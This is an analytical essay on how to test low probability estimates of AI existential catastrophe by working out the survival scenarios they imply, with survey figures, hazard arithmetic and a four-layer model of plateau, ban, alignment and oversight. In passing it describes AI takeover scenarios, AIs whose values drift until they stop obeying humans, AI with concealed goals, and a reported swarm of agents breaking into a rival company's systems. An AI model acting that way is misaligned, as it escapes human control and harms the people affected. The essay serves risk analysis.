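# Testing low estimates of AI existential risk by working out the scenarios they imply

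## What a low estimate of AI risk leaves to be explained

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers differ on what counts. The research group Convergence Analysis includes permanent disempowerment and dystopia. Some people who quote a probability mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others mean the collapse of civilisation. A person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is informally called P(doom), a term that L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces to a Boston programmer in 2009.

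Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and about the stronger systems that might follow it. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the usual argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future about as worthless to humans as an empty universe. Third, systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gathering resources over time. The second step would fail if there were alignment, meaning that AI systems have goals that do not lead them to harm humanity. The third would fail if there were oversight, meaning that people can detect and stop AI systems whose goals are harmful.

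Estimates of the risk range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. In December 2024 AI Impacts, Grace's research project, asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The median answer was 10% and the mean about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); a year earlier the median had been 5%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a lower quartile of 1%, so at least a quarter of these researchers gave a low estimate, meaning a few per cent or less. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction alone at over 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is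 there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who commented that anybody who produces such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### The other 99%

If the numbers are guesses, it makes sense to look at what a person would have to believe for a given guess to be right. Either AI causes an existential catastrophe this century or it does not. Call a concrete account of how humanity avoids one a survival scenario, and suppose that a forecaster has sorted all the futures without a catastrophe into scenarios S₁ to Sₙ, which do not overlap and leave nothing out. Then

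P(catastrophe) + P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) = 1.

Someone who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 1% assigns the other 99% to scenarios in which no such catastrophe occurs. Those scenarios can still include serious harm, such as a century with mass unemployment and a terrible AI accident from which humanity recovers.

The equation is trivial and can't show by itself whether the estimate is right. It is useful because a modest error in the 99% can be large relative to the 1%. Suppose the forecaster has put 60% on AI progress stalling and, after thinking about how a stall would come about, lowers that to 55%. If half of the five points goes to catastrophe, the risk estimate rises from 1% to 3.5%, but if all five go to some other survival scenario, it stays at 1%.

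An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts for the probability that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 2% for a world of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% for a world of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. (A catastrophe on that scale could fall well short of an existential one, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts survey.) Anyone who accepts both medians and gives 2% as an overall estimate assigns almost no probability to rapid progress, perhaps without noticing.

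People can easily reach a low estimate without picturing any of the futures it depends on. Suppose a person hears the case for catastrophe as a chain of six claims and gives each one even odds, assuming the claims before it hold. Multiplying the six halves gives 1/64, or about 1.6%. Asked what happens in the other 98.4%, this person can say only that at least one claim fails. But their odds already put half of the total probability on futures in which the first claim is false. If that claim is that people will build AI more capable than themselves, the person has given even odds that nobody will, and might well reject those odds on seeing them written down. Raising the first claim to 95% and leaving the rest alone nearly doubles the estimate, to about 3%.

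The usual ways of asking for estimates do little to reveal such commitments. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Each gave a probability, a 90% interval, a brief explanation and the most likely cause of a catastrophe from a list of four. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, but the models had to distinguish only among bad futures. Human forecasters who answer the same kind of question probably do have some picture of the good ones, often a vague extension of the present. A default future is a survival scenario that a forecaster assumes, usually without stating it, unless given reason to think otherwise.

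### Where the method comes from

People were writing out possible futures as a way to think about them long before the debate over AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. Planners at the oil company Shell took up the technique in the early 1970s, and their scenarios led managers to think about a steep rise in oil prices before the shock of 1973. The practice became known as scenario planning. Convergence Analysis, which recommends it for AI policy, describes it as a group of methods for judging a strategy against several plausible futures. The planner picks a few uncertain features of the world, such as how soon AGI arrives and how hard alignment is, and combines their possible values, so that two features with three values each give nine scenarios.

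A scenario planner wants a strategy that holds up across the scenarios and need not say how likely any of them is. That is a large part of scenario planning's appeal in a field where, as Convergence Analysis notes, months of argument in one tournament failed to bring the estimates of domain experts and skilled generalist forecasters together. Convergence Analysis also describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 features and more than 15 million possible combinations, which the researchers reduced to four narratives. Four may be enough for a planner, but a forecaster with a 1% estimate still has to account for the probability of the futures that were left out.

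The AI Vignettes Project came closer to a test of belief. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that participants write plausible future histories of AI and then attack the implausible parts of each other's work. They might ask whether the US government would do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists checking that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions as one of the project's purposes, and says that "proposed safe scenarios" and extinction scenarios especially need this check. Writers would revise their stories until objections to their realism died down.

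Grace said in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* that workshop participants tended to get sidetracked while writing their stories and that there had not been much critique. Without critique, a future history shows that its author could imagine it but gives little reason to assign it a probability of 30% or 60%. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he published in 2021, probably began at the workshop. At a later event, described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, participants wrote a scenario in five stages running from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then discussed questions such as what probability they would give to human disempowerment, or to a good future, after seeing a colleague's scenario up to a certain stage.

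Grace's 2022 essay lists gaps in the argument for AI catastrophe and follows most of them with a short scenario labelled "What it might look like if this gap matters". One gap is that a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to bring it about, whereas the argument depends on systems that do. If this gap matters, Grace writes, AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast as a person with that job would, they rarely do anything shocking, and the world looks a lot like the present one. Another gap is that the pressures towards goal-directed AI may be too weak to produce much of it. In that case, demand is mostly for systems that turn inputs into outputs in a known way, as GPT and DALL-E did when Grace was writing, and strongly goal-directed systems stay a small part of the economy.

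An objection such as "AI may not be goal-directed" is hard to check on its own, but the pictures of the world that such objections imply are easier to check. Demand has not stayed with systems that only transform inputs. The L.A. Times describes companies, consumers and governments handing more and more tasks to AI agents, which answer email, make sales calls and negotiate contracts. The Walmart picture has held up better, since an agent can do all of those things without any wish to control the world. But the same article reports that a swarm of 700 agents inside OpenAI broke into a rival company's systems in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem, and a world in which AI rarely does anything shocking would not have many episodes like that.

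Grace attached no probabilities to the scenarios and warned that some of the gaps might be fillable. Not all of the scenarios end safely, either. In one, AI systems are somewhat superhuman but lack the rights, positions and private fortunes they would need to gain power. Grace adds that they might still take power in the long run, as they become more capable. This scenario describes a delay, so a forecaster who uses it to support a low estimate for the whole century still needs to explain what happens afterwards.

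In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, an April 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Colbourn (2023) asked people who thought the risk serious but put it at only 1 to 10%, "what is happening in the other 90-99%?" A day later he added a request for detailed stories, observing that there were plenty of tales of doom and asking where the matching tales of success were. The only collection he could point to was a world-building contest, and he thought everyone in its winning entry behaved far too sensibly.

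The replies ranged from a future history in ten steps to plain refusals. JoshuaBlake reasoned, much like the person with the six claims, that arguments for doom need several hypotheses to hold at once, which is unlikely from the start. Sanjay said that putting doom below 10% did not mean he could describe the other possibilities. His position is coherent, but one of the main disputes between people with high and low estimates is whether it is adequate.

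Colbourn asked about the risk given that AGI exists. Someone who says 1% mainly because they expect AGI never to arrive has not answered that question, and might give a much higher figure if they assumed AGI exists.

### The order of the task

The test therefore starts with the estimate and then moves to the futures. A low estimate can remain unchanged after all six steps.

1. Fix what the estimate says: which outcome it covers, by what date and on what conditions.
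2. Divide the future into catastrophe, a manageable number of survival scenarios, and a residual for futures that nobody has described. Give each a probability, and make the total 1.
3. Identify the default futures, which are the survival scenarios that carry most of the weight.
4. Write out at least the heaviest of them as a sequence of events, and question each step as a hostile reader would.
5. Correct for bias, because listing a possibility or telling it as a story tends to make it seem more probable than it did before.
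6. Compare the result with the numbers of other forecasters and with what has happened in the world since the forecaster first settled on the estimate.

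## Fix what the estimate says: outcome, time span and conditions

The choice of outcome, date and conditions can change an estimate of AI risk more than argument does. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week debate between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the debate. They gave 7.6% for a broader set of bad outcomes by the same date.

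### The outcome

The sceptics' 0.12% covers extinction and one kind of collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Their 7.6% covers extinction, a halving of the population, and a world in which well-being in the median country is below 4 out of 10. (Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.) For an outcome of intermediate breadth, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, they gave 1%. The worried group's medians, from the narrowest outcome to the broadest, were 20%, 32% and 35%. Broadening the outcome therefore multiplies the sceptics' figure by about 60 but less than doubles the worried group's.

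Almost all of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from low well-being. They gave 4% to people using AI to cause great harm, for example by building a global surveillance state, and 2.5% to AI making life worse without anyone intending it. By most definitions, a surveillance state would be an existential catastrophe if it never fell, but not if it fell after twenty years. The survey had no question about how long the low well-being would last, so the sceptics' probability of existential catastrophe in the usual broad sense could be well above 0.12%.

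Even with a fixed definition, forecasters can misjudge what it includes. One sceptic raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed much later. The same person then cut it to 0.2% after working out that the economic collapse in the definition would mean the death of about 85% of humanity. One worried participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to AI takeovers that leave people alive, so the drop does not indicate greater confidence in AI.

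A forecaster's estimate also depends on how they class such takeovers. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, replying to Colbourn's request for good outcomes, put the probability of doom in single digits if doom meant that AIs suddenly take over the world and quickly kill everyone. His figure was higher for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. He thought the most likely future was one in which governments regulate AI in time and most misalignment is slight. Competition then pushes people to hand AIs every kind of job, including management, until AIs effectively control the world and humans live in comfortable retirement. Colbourn objected that subtle misalignment in such a world could still erase nearly all of the future's value. He later found that Barnett had published a story of doom a month earlier that begins in almost the same way, but in which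 the AIs' values drift until they stop listening to humans.

Whether humanity has survived in Barnett's hopeful version depends on the definition. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count three outcomes as not surviving: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They do not count AI systems taking political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, so Barnett's retired humans have survived as long as they can still choose how to live. The definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) includes any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and permanent rule by AIs might well be one. A forecaster who considers only a sudden takeover also leaves out a gradual route that Kasirzadeh describes, in which smaller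 harms from AI could weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse.

A market on the prediction site Manifold uses a more demanding standard, under which an outcome is "okay" only if humanity achieves at least 20% of the value it could have attained. A flourishing civilisation spread over hundreds of galaxies might fail that test, because humanity could in principle reach billions of them.

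Deaths are easier to count, but a death toll can include temporary disasters and miss permanent losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey sets its threshold at more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, which includes a billion deaths followed by a full recovery but excludes a takeover that kills no one. Other surveys use much lower thresholds. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counts more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at more than 10% for 18 of 24 areas of risk.

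The table applies six definitions to four futures, ignoring deadlines.

| What counts as the catastrophe | Most people die, then society recovers | AIs rule, but people run their own lives | People survive without meaningful choices | AIs take over peacefully and humanity slowly dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover that kills everyone | No | No | No | No |
| Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | No | No | No | Yes |
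| Extinction, lasting near-extinction or loss of autonomy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Yes | No | No | No |
| Less than 20% of attainable value | Probably not | Possibly | Probably | Probably |

The forecaster also has to decide when AI counts as the cause. The question about 60% of humanity included any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. One sceptic, who put the probability at 1.5%, found it hard to think of a disaster on that scale, other than an asteroid strike, that would not involve AI in a major way.

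### The time span

The annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the probability over *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four major natural pandemics in a hundred years. A constant hazard of 4% a year gives a 33.5% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of at least one over ten years. The group forecast only 22%, since a constant hazard is a starting point that forecasters can depart from when they have a reason.

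The same formula converts a probability P₁ over T₁ years into a probability P₂ over T₂ years:

P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₁)^(T₂/T₁).

A risk of 1% per century compounds to 26% over 3,000 years, and Cappelen and colleagues have a span of a few thousand years in mind. Anyone who gives 1% for both the first century and the longer span expects the risk to fall almost to zero after the first century. That would require existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and the survival scenarios would have to include a way for humanity to reach it.

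Comparisons across time go wrong if the outcome changes as well. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that sceptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over 1,000 years. A constant hazard that gives 30% over 1,000 years gives 2.7% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100:

1 − 0.70^(77/1000) ≈ 0.027.

The 30% is for the broad set of outcomes, for which the sceptics gave 7.6% by 2100. That is nearly three times what a constant hazard would produce, so on the broad definition they put more than a proportionate share of the risk in this century. Comparing the 30% with the 0.12%, which is for a narrower set of outcomes, makes it look as if they expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2100.

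Someone who did give 0.12% by 2100 and 30% over 1,000 years for the same outcome would imply that the annual hazard is about 25 times higher after 2100 than before. That view is possible, and one sceptic in the study said that their estimate would be substantially different for later centuries, because AGI would take a long time to build, a long time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everyone. Such an estimate depends heavily on the cut-off date.

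Forecasts for several dates show roughly how the hazard changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the probability that more than a tenth of humanity would die. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median estimates were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If each date means the end of the year, the hazard is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. Anyone who accepts these figures needs to explain why the hazard halves after 2050. For slow progress, the medians were 0.08%, 1% and 2%, which imply that the hazard more than doubles after 2030 and then falls after 2050.

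### The conditions

A conditional estimate assumes that something else has happened, usually that AGI exists. It relates to the overall estimate as follows:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe given no AGI).

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%. The chance of AGI multiplied by the risk given AGI cannot exceed 1%, so the risk given AGI is at most 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. It is lower if weaker AI accounts for part of the 1%. If the chance of AGI were only 5%, the risk given AGI could be as high as 20% with the same overall risk.

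Rosenberg and colleagues checked their participants' answers with the same rule, that the probability of a condition times the risk given that condition cannot exceed the overall risk. They asked anyone who broke it to revise, and discarded six of 647 sets of forecasts because they were still inconsistent.

Some conditions are easy to overlook. The experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* assumed business as usual, so someone who expects strong new regulation could accept all their figures and still give lower estimates of their own. The survey that produced the sceptics' 7.6% assumed that nothing other than AI causes extinction.

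A forecaster can also build an overall estimate from conditional ones, weighting each by the probability of its condition. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), quotes the institute as reporting that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress. That leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case lies between the median risk estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This range is rough because the post disputes reading the experts' answers as probabilities, and the scenario weights and risk figures come from surveys in different years.

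Multiplying medians also may not give the median overall estimate, because the person in the middle on one question may be at the edge on another. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 10%, 80% and 90%, and the risk given AGI at 30%, 20% and 1%. Ignoring risk without AGI, their overall estimates are 3%, 16% and 0.9%. The median of these is 3%, but multiplying the median chance of AGI (80%) by the median risk given AGI (20%) gives 16%.

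The sceptics' answers about the next 1,000 years are a real example of this. Their medians for the broad set of outcomes were 7.6% before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023, with 70% for none of them happening. These add up to 109.6%, even though each sceptic's own answers may have added up to 100%. Doing the arithmetic for each person first and then taking the median is safer.

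### A form for stating an estimate

The form below covers what a reader needs to know about a published estimate, filled in for the sceptics' 0.12%.

| To fill in | The sceptics' estimate |
|---|---|
| The figure and whose it is | 0.12%, the median of eleven people whose answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2% in spring 2023 |
| What counts | Extinction, or a collapse of output or population lasting at least a million years |
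| A bad outcome that does not count | AIs take permanent control and leave billions of people alive |
| Time span | To 2100, about 77 years; 0.0016% a year if the hazard is constant |
| Conditions | None on how AI develops |
| Chance of AGI in that time | 90%, for AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains |
| Highest risk given AGI that fits | About 0.13%, and only roughly, because the 90% is a separate median |

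The entry for AGI narrows down which default futures the sceptics can have in mind. They give such AI a 90% chance, so they can't get to 0.12% by assuming that it never arrives. Some of them argued, though, that it would still lack the physical abilities needed to do severe harm.

Well-known estimates differ in both the time span and the scenarios they cover. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's figure covers only the period before 2070 and one type of scenario. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure covers the next hundred years, and Ord thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would arrive after that.

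Two people who both put the risk at 1% by 2100 may have very different views. One check is to ask how each estimate would change if AGI arrived tomorrow. Someone who had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2100 might jump to 20%, while someone who already thought it nearly certain would stay close to 1%. If moving the deadline to 2200 raises one person's estimate to 10% and barely changes the other's, the first person's 1% depends on most of the risk coming after 2100. They may also disagree about whether Barnett's retired humans count as having survived.

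Some percentages are the share of people who expect a catastrophe, not the probability of one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Each of those respondents could have thought this outcome 51% or 99% likely.

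## Divide the future into scenarios and do the arithmetic

Once the outcome, the date and the conditions are clear, the forecaster can partition the future into scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. If scenarios overlap, the forecaster counts some futures twice. If the list leaves out some possibilities, the forecaster can make the probabilities add up to 1 only by giving the listed scenarios probability that belongs to the missing ones. All the futures within a scenario must also have the same outcome, either catastrophe or survival.

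### Named worlds, combined factors and trees

The quickest way to start is to name a few possible futures. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe five in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but disappointing. In Futurama, AI brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, people still use it as a tool, and the results are mostly good. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology comes with mass surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny rich elite. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves until they resemble an alien civilisation, and they treat humans kindly. In Paperclipalypse, AIs are just as powerful, but humanity dies out.

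This list was modeled on five worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. His worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, whereas Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures of their AI worlds, futures that fit none of the five, and moves from one world to another. They assign no probabilities. They also accept that one person could call a future Futurama while another calls the same future AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson answered that it could fit any of three of the worlds.

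Forecasters have assigned probabilities to the five worlds. The creator of the prediction market *Which AI future will we get?* promised to resolve it to the closest world if none applies, so every future counts as exactly one world. Traders gave 6% to AI-Fizzle, 36% to Futurama, 9% to AI-Dystopia, 19% to Singularia and 30% to Paperclipalypse. Nobody could collect winnings after Paperclipalypse, so its price is a poor guide to its probability. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which leaves 25.5% for the other two. The two groups nearly agree on Singularia but differ by a factor of about three on AI-Dystopia, perhaps because the border between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is partly subjective.

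AI-Dystopia makes a low estimate harder to defend, because a permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the Metaculus figure and puts existential catastrophe at 1% has to believe that an AI dystopia would have at most about a 1 in 26 chance of being permanent, even if Paperclipalypse has no chance of happening. Splitting AI-Dystopia into temporary and permanent versions would make this belief explicit.

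Scenarios can still overlap in a longer list. *60+ Possible Futures* asks readers how much probability they would put on each of its entries, which include "Slow take-off AI", "Lawful AI" and "Human retirement". All three could be true at once if AI developed gradually, obeyed the law and did all the work while people lived in leisure. The list is more useful as a check for omissions, though long lists also sway judgement. For example, it includes futures in which a nuclear war or a supervolcano ends humanity before anyone builds AGI. A forecaster needs to include these futures because humanity avoids extinction from AI in them only by going extinct from another cause.

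Planners often build scenarios by combining uncertain factors. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, uses six: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how much people use it, how many workers it displaces and how far nations cooperate. Each factor has a score from 1 to 5, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, and the report describes five of them. The office developed the method in 2023, using five factors with two extreme values each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible or incoherent ones left 13, and experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

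In two of the 2026 scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows before 2030. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. It mainly assists workers in the first of these and mainly replaces them in the second. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and has picked up concealed goals in training.

The office says that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of its work. A forecaster who tried to assign them would have difficulty because the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The real future could combine elements of several or pass from one into another. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to Slow Burn and 20% to Take-Off. The office's outlook for Slow Burn after 2030 includes a possible sudden breakthrough, so a future that is slow until 2030 and explosive afterwards could count as both. Judging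 the scenarios only by the state of the world at the end of 2030 would reduce the overlap, but a low estimate of existential risk covers the whole century.

The five scenarios also leave out most combinations. None describes very capable AI with low adoption, which the office notes is possible. All five assume that the British government does not intervene, so any probabilities would also be conditional on that assumption.

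The method still helps forecasters find possibilities they have missed. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same low score for capability, but defenders keep up with attackers in one and fall behind in the other, so slow progress alone does not determine how much harm AI does. The office also groups scenarios by whether, by 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or beats experts at nearly all of them. These groups are close to a partition, and a forecaster could assign probabilities to them if the thresholds were precise.

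A scenario's name can also mislead. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios based on the speed of progress and the number of leading developers, each with two endings. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, a company's last big training run brings only modest gains. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Someone who gives Plateau 60% because they expect AI to stall would be including some futures in which AI doesn't stall.

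A tree divides the future with one yes-or-no question at a time. Each question splits the remaining futures into those where the answer is yes and those where it is no, so the scenarios don't overlap or leave gaps. But a tree reduces a century to a few answers and leaves out most of the detail that would make a scenario vivid. A forecaster can use a tree to calculate the totals, combinations of factors to look for missing branches, and named worlds as a starting point for the stories.

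### Four chances to survive

The tree that Cappelen and colleagues propose has four questions, and humanity survives at the first yes.

1. **Technical plateau.** Does the science prove too hard for anyone to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity?
2. **Ban.** If not, does humanity ban research into such AI? (Cappelen and colleagues call this a cultural plateau.)
3. **Alignment.** If not, do the goals of extremely powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity?
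4. **Oversight.** If not, can people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to do it?

Let T, B, A and O be the probabilities of a yes, each on the assumption that all the earlier answers were no. Then

P(doom) = (1 − T) × (1 − B) × (1 − A) × (1 − O).

The assumption about earlier answers keeps the forecaster from counting any future twice. Cappelen and colleagues use the analogy of a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. The chance of being stranded is the chance that the first company sends no boat, multiplied by the chance that the second sends none given that the first sent none. If both send boats, it doesn't matter which gets the credit. Similarly, a future with both a scientific barrier and a ban counts once, as a technical plateau.

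Cappelen and colleagues apply the formula to five invented forecasters.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** | **65.61%** |

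Moderate differences in the inputs produce huge differences in the result. The pessimist thinks each layer of protection is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four layers the pessimist's probability of doom is 9⁴, or 6,561, times the strong optimist's. Someone who can say only that each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working gets a probability of doom anywhere from 32% to 81%.

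Multiplying down a column also gives the probability of each survival scenario. The alignment fan puts 10% on a technical plateau, 18% on a ban (20% of the remaining 90%), 36% on alignment and 14.4% on oversight. These and the 21.6% for doom add up to 100%.

The strong optimist's column puts 90% on a technical plateau and 9% on a ban, even though it appears equally confident in all four kinds of protection. Alignment and oversight matter in only the remaining 1% of futures. Anyone who fills in a column like that should check whether they really think AI is 90% likely to stall.

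The exact wording of the questions matters too. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau strictly, so that it also rules out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. Some people would call an AI aligned if it faithfully obeyed a group bent on mass murder, and a forecaster who uses the word that way needs a further question about misuse. The questions must also all cover the same period. For an estimate that ends in 2100, the first question becomes whether dangerous AI stays out of reach until then.

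Some ways to survive may not fit any of the four questions well. Cappelen and colleagues mention divine or alien intervention, people uploading their minds and merging with AI, and a stable deadlock among hostile AIs. They treat most of these as odd cases of alignment or oversight, but suggest that other people could add a fifth, residual layer for "other survival stories". If this layer has a 20% chance of working when everything else has failed, it lowers a P(doom) of 1% to 0.8%. To lower it to 0.5%, the forecaster would have to give an unknown rescue a 50% chance of working after all the known ones have failed.

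Cappelen and colleagues also suggest accounting separately for the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. The two kinds of risk can be hard to separate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some experts thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others thought the non-AI routes were substantial risks themselves.

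### What a 1% estimate requires of the layers

Cappelen and colleagues use their tree to argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together at most 80% leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep doom under 5%, alignment and oversight must then save humanity in at least 75% of those cases, since 5% ÷ 20% = 25%. In general,

required success of alignment and oversight = 1 − target ÷ (1 − probability of a plateau).

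For a target of 1% the requirement rises to 95%, and for the sceptics' median of 0.12% it rises to 99.4%. The table gives the figures for other views about plateaus.

| Probability of either plateau | Needed for a 5% risk | Needed for a 1% risk | Needed for a 0.12% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Nothing | 80% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.76% |
| 20% | 93.75% | 98.75% | 99.85% |

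The bottom row may be closest to current expert opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. A forecaster who accepts the 80% and thinks AGI could threaten humanity can give the plateau scenarios at most 20%. One who thinks AGI would not yet be that dangerous can give them more, but then has to explain why AI would stop improving after reaching AGI and before becoming a threat.

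These requirements are less demanding than they sound because alignment and oversight both help meet them. If alignment succeeds 80% of the time and oversight catches 75% of the failures, the overall success rate is the required 95%, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Reaching 99.4% requires about 92% from each if the two rates are equal.

A low estimate looks even easier to reach when all four layers are counted. If each has a 68% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, P(doom) is 0.32⁴, or about 1%. For a P(doom) of 0.12%, each needs about an 81% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's 90% figures are too high because of the difficulties each layer faces, but a forecaster can reach 1% without those figures, and without being certain that AI will stall or that alignment is easy.

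Such an estimate depends on having all four layers. Removing one divides P(doom) by that layer's chance of failing, so if each layer has a 68% chance of success, P(doom) roughly triples. Someone who rules out a technical plateau has three layers left and a P(doom) of 3.3%. If they also rule out a ban, it is 10%. To get back to 1%, they would need a success rate of about 78% from each of three layers, or 90% from each of two. Like the strong optimist's column, the even spread puts most of the probability on AI never becoming dangerous, with 68% on a technical plateau and another 22% on a ban.

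### When the layers fail together

The 68% figures are correct only if the forecaster has taken the earlier failures into account. Alignment matters only in futures where extremely powerful AI exists and nobody has banned it, and the reasons nobody banned it may also make alignment harder. A forecaster who estimates how likely alignment is to work in the world in general may therefore give too high a number.

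A race between companies and states to build the strongest AI is one possible common cause. It would make a ban less likely, leave less time for work on alignment and encourage people to skimp on oversight. Say that the chance of such a race is 50%. If it happens, a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 40% chance of working, and if it does not, each has a 96% chance. The average is still 68%. Keep the technical plateau at 68% as well, unaffected by the race. Then

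P(doom) = 0.32 × (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.04³) ≈ 3.5%.

This 3.5% is more than three times the 1% that comes from treating the layers as independent. The four-layer formula also gives 3.5% if the forecaster estimates each layer's chance of working given that the earlier layers failed. The failure of a ban is evidence of a race, which lowers the chance that alignment works from 68% to 43.5%. If alignment fails as well, a race is almost certain, and the chance that oversight works falls to about 40%.

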